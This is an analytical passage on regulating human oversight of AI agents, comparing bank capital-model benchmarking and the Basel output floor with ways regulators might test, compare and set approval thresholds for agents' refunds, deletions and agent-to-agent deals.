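Banks' answers differ even when regulators write the formula. *The EBA publishes its annual assessment of banks' internal approaches for capital requirements calculation* (2026) reports average dispersion of 8% in the main part of the standardised approach, which doesn't rely on banks' own models. Banks differed, for example, over which sector a company belongs to. Deployers given a single official oversight rule would probably also disagree about some labels.

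Supervisors also judge whether the differences are justified. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) says that, on average, supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, about 10–13% were unjustifiably low, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. One would expect this imbalance if banks gain from low estimates, but it doesn't prove that they lowered them on purpose.

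Supervisors don't always learn anything new from the exercise. In 49% of responses about how they had used the results, supervisors said they had not used them to identify new underestimates. The EBA explains that in many cases they were already dealing with the problem in other ways. A regulator of agents would start with less information, so its first exercise might be more useful than the latest one for banks.

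### The output floor

Supervisors eventually limited how much banks could gain from their own models. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), a bank's risk-weighted assets from internal models may be no lower than 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approaches. If the standardised figure is 100 billion euros and the bank's model gives 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. If its model gives 80 billion, the bank can use that figure because it is above this output floor.

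The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) describes reducing excessive variability as a key aim of the wider reforms, and cites the Committee's own empirical analyses and the loss of faith in banks' reported ratios during the financial crisis. Those analyses could show that banks disagreed, but not that 72.5% was the right floor. That figure was a compromise. Thompson and Chon (2017) reported in *New bank rules are kind without being weak* that the United States wanted 75%, European countries wanted 70%, and the Committee had first proposed a floor as high as 90%.

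A floor must also be based on something the firm doesn't estimate itself. The December 2013 study found that an existing floor for certain complex trades varied more between banks than any of the modelled measures it was meant to constrain, because banks calculated the floor with models too.

The output floor remains contested. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the average increase in EU banks' risk charges at 8% once the rules apply in full in 2033. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to review the floor. In March 2026, American regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk but keeping them, without an output floor, for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul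 of capital framework*.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks can eventually compare many of their estimates with what happened. The EBA compares estimated default probabilities with default rates averaged over ten years. For each type of loan, the average estimate was higher than the average default rate, which offers some reassurance that banks in general were not too optimistic. No deployer has ten years of error records from its current agent, and the next model update may make even last month's errors a poor guide to future ones.

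Bank supervisors have faced a milder version of this problem with loans to governments, which rarely default. The July 2013 study found that risk weights varied most for these loans. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Serious errors by agents are probably closer in frequency to government defaults than to missed credit card payments, so deployers with little evidence may disagree widely even if they are all honest.

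More data would not solve everything, because the true level of risk is unknown for banks too. The Committee warned that two banks could report identical figures, both based on faulty estimates.

Timing is also a problem. The EBA's June 2026 credit report uses data from December 2024. An 18-month delay is tolerable for mortgages, but a deployer might change its agent's model several times in that period. A regulator could collect answers to 100 written cases much faster and repeat the exercise whenever deployers changed their rules.

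Banks also report a common quantity, the capital they need, so a supervisor can express a disagreement in euros. A kappa of 0.5 doesn't show whether the disputed cases involve 20-euro vouchers or medical files. The regulator has to estimate the harm in each case separately.

### Do people agree about the risk of AI systems?

An early study suggests that the categories in the EU's AI Act leave room for disagreement. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, assessed 106 AI systems used in businesses under the draft Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

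The study measured how often the draft gave a clear answer, not how often two people reached the same one. Suppose two lawyers agreed on every clear system and each tossed a coin for every unclear one. They would agree on 80% of the systems, for a kappa of about 0.58. Agreement between real lawyers would be higher if they reasoned alike about the unclear systems, and lower if they also disagreed about systems the institute found clear.

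These results are out of date because the final Act changed the test. It exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, so classifying a system now requires another judgement. Article 6 also requires the Commission to give practical examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk. These examples should help classify a whole system, but a high-risk recruitment agent can take both trivial and serious actions.

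Evidence about single actions is also limited. When Waghmare and Sufi checked their ratings of how reversible tools are, the two sets of ratings matched only about half the time and were not independent.

An exercise on agent oversight would have to compare how deployers' rules treat identical actions. In the British survey, each financial firm classified its own agents, so their answers could reflect differences in the agents as well as in the rules. The case studies from IMDA and the FSB likewise describe what each firm does with its own agent. The bank exercises offer a tested design, but their success wouldn't guarantee that deployers could classify written cases consistently.

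### Preparing for the test

Deployers that know the cases in advance can prepare their answers. The simplest way to cheat is to claim that a person approves an action when nobody does, though a check of the live system may reveal this. A deployer could also add narrow exceptions to its rule. If a published case involves a 600-euro refund for a kettle, the deployer could require approval for kettle refunds but let the agent refund 600 euros for a toaster without approval. If it lowered its limit for all refunds to 599 euros, its test result would improve because its rule was stricter.

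New cases can expose narrow exceptions. Suppose a deployer matches the most common answer on 48 of 50 published cases but only 33 of 50 new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator could publish old cases for deployers to learn from, write new ones each year, and keep about 20 secret to reuse every time. The December 2013 study similarly repeated some of the first study's portfolios to see whether variation had changed.

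Even honest deployers may drift towards the middle of the group, since that is the easiest way to avoid questions. Suppose five firms require approval for refunds above 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 euros. After seeing the results, the two strictest firms raise their limits to the median of 1,000, while the two laxest defend and keep theirs. The firms now agree more, but their average limit has risen from 1,740 to 2,000 euros.

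The Basel Committee foresaw this danger in July 2013. It warned against letting benchmarks look like "safe harbour" estimates, which banks could adopt without further justification, and against reducing variation in ways that lowered risk weights overall. A regulator of AI agents could ask every deployer to justify its answers in a few randomly chosen cases, including some where the deployer agrees with the majority. A firm that copied the median would then still have to explain its rule.

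## Who should set the thresholds

A regulator can use common test cases to find out that Firm A requires approval for refunds above 500 euros and Firm B only above 5,000, but not to decide whether the firms should have been free to choose those limits. The FSB's June draft left the choice to firms, and many respondents supported or opposed that decision. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses, most from financial firms, their trade associations and technology companies.

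### Four positions

The financial industry mostly wants deployers to set their own thresholds. The draft adjusts its controls to the "materiality" of each AI use but does not specify what level is too high. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, supports this approach and calls firms "best suited" to work out their own method. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* also rejects uniform controls and would base the points at which an agent must stop for a person on the firm's own risk assessment. The bank still wants firms to look for rubber-stamping and record who authorised important actions.

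Others want regulators to set minimum levels of oversight that deployers may exceed. This means setting a *maximum* threshold. For example, a regulator could require approval for every refund above 2,000 euros and let firms choose a lower limit. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation in the United States, asks the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* to treat the FSB's practices as minimums. It also wants a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle customers' money. Finance Watch's *Response to Consultation* calls for supervisory standards that countries then write into law. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* objects to the draft using a firm's own risk appetite as the standard, because the firm may then create as much risk for society as its managers find acceptable. None of the three responses proposes a figure.

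A third possibility is for a sector body to publish default tiers, and for each deployer to follow them or explain why it doesn't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own standard for agents, wants firms to use common factors, such as reversibility and the authority to make transactions. But it opposes universal numerical thresholds, so the sector body would have to set the numbers for its default tiers itself. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives an example about unauthorised refunds, for which it recommends approved tools, transaction limits and a log of tool calls, with human approval as a supplement.

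Finally, regulators could judge results instead of thresholds. The officials at the Bank of England and the FSB who put accountability ahead of human approval lean towards this approach. The Universal Owners Council wants a named executive to answer for each material use of AI, even if another company built or runs the system.

The table applies the four positions to refunds, with invented figures for the minimum and the default.

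| Position | Firm A, limit of 500 euros | Firm B, limit of 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers set and justify their own limits | Shows the figures behind 500 | Shows the figures behind 5,000 |
| The regulator requires approval above 2,000 | Keeps its limit | Lowers its limit to 2,000 |
| A sector body sets a default of 1,000 | Keeps its limit | Adopts 1,000 or explains why not |
| The regulator judges outcomes | Answers for wrong refunds | Answers for wrong refunds |

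### The argument for discretion

The case for letting deployers decide has three premises:

1. Deployers know their own risks best.
2. Their circumstances differ, so no single threshold suits them all.
3. Fixed numbers soon go out of date.
4. Therefore deployers should set their own thresholds.

The first premise, that firms know their own risks best, is only partly true. Firm A knows more than a regulator about its customers and backups, but some of the evidence against the premise comes from its supporters. GFMA complains that AI providers do not give firms access to their training data or testing methods, which firms need to assess their risks. JPMorgan Chase suggests that policymakers set baseline minimum controls for outside suppliers.

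Firms cannot detect some risks on their own. Ekrem N, who responded as an individual, points out that a firm cannot know whether its competitors have all built on the same few AI models, so an authority has to collect that information.

Knowing a risk also doesn't give a firm a reason to report it honestly. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* warns that firms have an incentive to classify a use of AI in too low a tier to reduce oversight, and recommends that someone independent within the firm challenge the classification before the system goes live. EthicAI sells assurance services, but its recommendation doesn't require an outside assessor. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance.

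The second premise is much stronger. Using the earlier cost formula and figures, a uniform limit of 1,000 euros would be wrong for both firms. Firm B would have to review a 2,000-euro refund at a cost of 4 euros to prevent an average loss of 1.60. Firm A would stop reviewing a 750-euro refund, saving 4 euros but losing 6 on average. However, this is an argument against a *uniform* limit. If 1,000 euros were a minimum standard instead, Firm A could keep its stricter limit of 500, and only Firm B would pay for unnecessary reviews.

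Numerical limits do go out of date. In the formula, halving the error rate doubles the threshold, so if agents' error rates halved every year, a limit of 1,000 euros that was right today should be 4,000 in two years. GFMA predicts that rigid, technology-specific expectations will quickly become obsolete. Better Markets proposes a review at least every 18 to 24 months, as well as after incidents or large jumps in capability. An old limit that is too strict wastes reviewers' time, but this is fairly mild compared with a list of actions that omits something agents have only recently become able to do. Minimums without an amount, such as "no agent may approve its own request", should last longer than a limit in euros.

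The premises therefore support letting thresholds vary, but not letting each deployer choose in private. Regulation scholars have a name for an arrangement in between. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require firms to plan how they will achieve a public goal but let them choose the means. They contrast these with technology-based and performance-based rules. For refunds, the three might look like this:

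- **Technology-based:** a person must approve every refund above 1,000 euros.
- **Performance-based:** no more than 0.1% of the money refunded may go out by mistake.
- **Management-based:** the firm must calculate a threshold, record its reasons, test the result and revise it.

The management-based rule suits firms that differ widely, and it doesn't require the regulator to measure every firm's errors. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this approach for AI because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic. They compare it to a leash, which lets a dog move but protects other people only while somebody holds it.

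Checking how deployers set their thresholds takes time and expertise. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages, and that it is often unclear what counts as good management. If an inspector needs two days to check one deployer's reasons and tests, checking 200 deployers once a year takes 400 working days, or nearly two full-time inspectors. That is manageable, but only if the regulator has staff who can judge whether the deployers' calculations are sound.

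Management-based strategies have a mixed record in other fields. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that they can produce positive results, but that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Agents differ from factories, and deployers have more data about refunds than many firms have about pollution. But a firm can still write an excellent plan for its agent without changing what it does.

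### The argument for minimums

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Deployers don't bear all the harm their agents cause.
2. Comparing deployers requires a fixed point.
3. Competition pushes thresholds up.
4. Therefore regulators should set minimums.

The first premise is the strongest on either side. Better Markets describes a large AI lending platform whose independent monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. The firm declined to adopt an available model that discriminated less. The firm, rather than the rejected applicants who bore the harm, decided how much of it to prevent.

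A regulator could instead make firms pay for the harm they cause and let them set their own thresholds. This works only if the people harmed make claims. Suppose Firm A must fully compensate customers it wrongly refuses, but only one in five realises the refusal was wrong. If Firm A considers only what it expects to pay, it counts only a fifth of the loss, and the formula gives a threshold of 2,500 euros for reviewing refusals instead of 500.

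The second premise is true, but it doesn't require a binding minimum. A regulator could publish a reference limit of 1,000 euros and ask each firm to report its own limit relative to that figure. Firm A would report a limit half as high as the reference, and Firm B one five times as high. Unlike banks' output floor, the reference limit would not force either firm to change its rule.

Whether competition pushes thresholds up depends on who bears the loss. If Firm A stops reviewing large refunds, it loses more on wrong refunds than it saves, so competition gives it no reason to stop. But customers bear most of the loss from wrong refusals. Suppose Firm A reviews 400 refusals a month, averaging 1,500 euros, at 4 euros each. If 1% of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, the reviews cost 1,600 euros and save customers 4,800. Firm A gains only 480 euros if it keeps a tenth of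 that amount in future sales. A competitor that reviews no refusals is therefore 1,120 euros a month better off, and customers can't easily tell which firm is more careful.

That calculation shows an incentive but doesn't show that firms act on it. Better Markets warns that proportionality could become a "race to the bottom", but gives no example of a firm that relaxed its oversight because a competitor had done so.

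A minimum requirement, such as approval for payments above 2,000 euros, also does little good if reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, and the extra requests may tire them further. GFMA is right that regulators should judge whether oversight works, not just whether a review step exists. Where reviewers perform badly, a daily cap on the agent's payments may protect people better than another approval step.

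These arguments suggest that a firm can reasonably choose its own threshold when it bears nearly the whole loss, as with an overpaid refund. A regulator has good reason to set a minimum when customers or strangers bear the loss, or when nobody can repair it.

### Judging outcomes instead

A regulator that judged only outcomes would not need to choose a threshold. Reed and colleagues explain that under such rules, at least in theory, the reason for a failure doesn't matter. In their example, the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of people from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected that defence.

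In practice, the duty is less strict, because regulators publish guidance and are lenient with firms that follow it. Reed and colleagues therefore judge the real standard to be closer to due diligence than to a guarantee of results. This leaves open what threshold a diligent firm would set.

Outcomes are also poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a firm lets its agent delete data without approval and runs a 2% risk of a catastrophic loss each year. The firm has an 82% chance of going ten years without such a loss, and a regulator that looked only at results would probably consider it well run. If 200 firms took the same risk, about four would suffer the loss every year.

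Outcome rules work better for frequent, countable errors. Reed and colleagues suggest that, for now, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Firm A could meet that standard by showing that its agent makes no more wrong refunds per thousand than its clerks did.

### When a difference is justified

Whoever sets the thresholds, someone will have to decide whether a difference between two deployers' thresholds is acceptable. A workable test is to require only the laxer firm to justify the difference, by showing that it comes from a measured difference in error rate, catch rate or repair time, and not from whose losses the firm counts.

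Firm B's higher refund limit is based on a lower error rate and a lower catch rate. The catch rate should count only if the cases are harder to check. If Firm B sells machine parts and its reviewers need an engineer's report to spot a wrong refund, its limit of 5,000 euros may be fair. If the reviewers approve refunds without checking them, Firm B can justify at most 2,500 euros.

Firm B's lower error rate would be a good reason if the firm had more evidence for it than one error in 500 refunds. The table shows the formula's results, using Firm A's catch rate, if Firm B finds the same error rate in larger samples.

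| Errors found by Firm B | Highest plausible error rate | Limit at that rate | Limit at the best estimate, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1.1% | 450 euros | 2,500 euros |
| 3 in 1,500 | 0.58% | 860 euros | 2,500 euros |
| 30 in 15,000 | 0.29% | 1,750 euros | 2,500 euros |

A cautious regulator would use the third column, under which Firm B would benefit from collecting more evidence. Firm B could not justify a higher limit than Firm A's with the evidence it has now.

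Firm A is laxer than Firm B about deletions. Repair time might have justified this if Firm A could restore records more reliably, but its backups may expire before it notices a deletion, while Firm B notices deletions before its backups expire. Firm A should require approval for deletions, check its log more often or keep its backups longer.

A firm can also arrive at the same threshold as another for a bad reason. Firm A could match Firm B's 5,000 euros by ignoring its customers' losses, so a regulator should ask for the inputs each firm used even when their thresholds are the same.

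The test deliberately leaves out the cost of a review. A firm in Zurich that pays reviewers twice as much as one in Lisbon would get twice the threshold from the formula, but an error harms its customers just as much. Some will find this too harsh, since wages are a real cost. A regulator could use official statistics to allow for wages, but not for delays the firm caused by hiring too few reviewers.

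### Small deployers

A small firm may never have enough data to pass this test. If a shop pays 50 refunds a month, its provider will probably replace the model before the shop has collected the 1,500 refunds it needs. Having a person approve every refund would cost the shop 200 euros a month, at 4 euros per approval. The shop may be able to afford that, but under this test only large firms can earn a higher threshold.

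Default tiers would help, because the shop could adopt a limit based on other firms' evidence. Small firms could also pool their data. Thirty such shops using the same agent would have 1,500 refunds in one month. If they found three errors, the pooled error rate would be 0.2%. But all three errors might come from one shop with an unusual returns policy, and that shop's own rate would then be 6%. So each shop would still need to check that its refunds resemble the others'.

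Many small firms don't choose their AI. *Response to Consultation*, from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), explains that a supplier may add AI to a product a bank already uses, without giving the bank meaningful access to the underlying model. ICBA wants regulators to accept reasonable reliance on qualified suppliers and independent assurance, and to publish examples of what they expect from a small bank. It also fears that voluntary practices will become supervisory expectations. Comply-or-explain could have that effect on small firms, which don't have the staff to write a convincing explanation.

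EthicAI proposes that every firm apply every practice, but in less depth if the firm is small or the use is less material. A small firm might record its risk classification in a simple register, while a larger one would also have someone independent challenge it. Better Markets insists that the risk of the use, rather than the firm's size, should determine the minimum oversight. ICBA's position is similar in that it wants controls to depend on an agent's permissions. Under either Better Markets' or ICBA's approach, a small bank's agent that summarises documents would need little oversight, and one that starts payments would need much more.

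### Two rules for one transaction

Everything so far assumes that one deployer's rule covers the whole action. Suppose a hotel's purchasing agent complains to Firm A's agent about broken lamps worth 3,000 euros, and the two agents settle on a refund of 450 euros. Firm A requires approval only above 500 euros. The hotel requires approval for outgoing payments above 1,000 euros, so its rule does not cover a refund it receives. Both firms have followed their rules, and the hotel has lost 2,550 euros.

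Each side needs a rule for its own possible losses, including those from bad settlements. Applying the stricter of the two rules to the whole transaction wouldn't protect both sides. If the agents had settled on 900 euros, an employee at Firm A would have had to approve the refund, but that employee would check whether Firm A was paying too much, not whether the hotel was receiving too little. The log would correctly record human approval, even though nobody had reviewed the settlement on the hotel's behalf.

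Limits can also multiply as agents pass on work. If the hotel lets its agent spend 5,000 euros, and the agent gives five suppliers' agents the same authority, the hotel could owe 25,000 euros. The agent should divide the limit among them. Ramasamy S wants the FSB to pay more attention to risks that arise when one agent hands work to another. These risks are harder to control when the agents belong to different companies.

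JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms avoid implicit trust between agents. It calls for shared standards that let each system establish who is acting, within what scope and with what authorisation, and for records that trace authority through several hand-offs. With such a standard, the hotel's agent could prove that a manager had approved a purchase of up to 5,000 euros, though Firm A would still not know whether the manager had read the request. The need to exchange approvals is still the strongest argument for common standards, because two firms can't do so if each describes approvals in its own format.

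Firms also can't test their agents with every other agent they might meet. AI Standards Lab argues that testing agents separately doesn't show how they will behave together. As the main control, it recommends introducing agents gradually, with transaction caps and automatic cut-offs. Firm A could start by capping total refunds agreed with other companies' agents at 2,000 euros a day.

The law may eventually give each side a reason to watch for the other's mistakes. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that holds the user of an automated contracting system responsible for the system's transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the hotel's agent ordered 45 lamps instead of 40, the hotel would probably have to pay. If the agent ordered 4,000 lamps for 60 rooms, Firm A should have noticed the mistake, so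 it would be wise to have a person check with the hotel before shipping.
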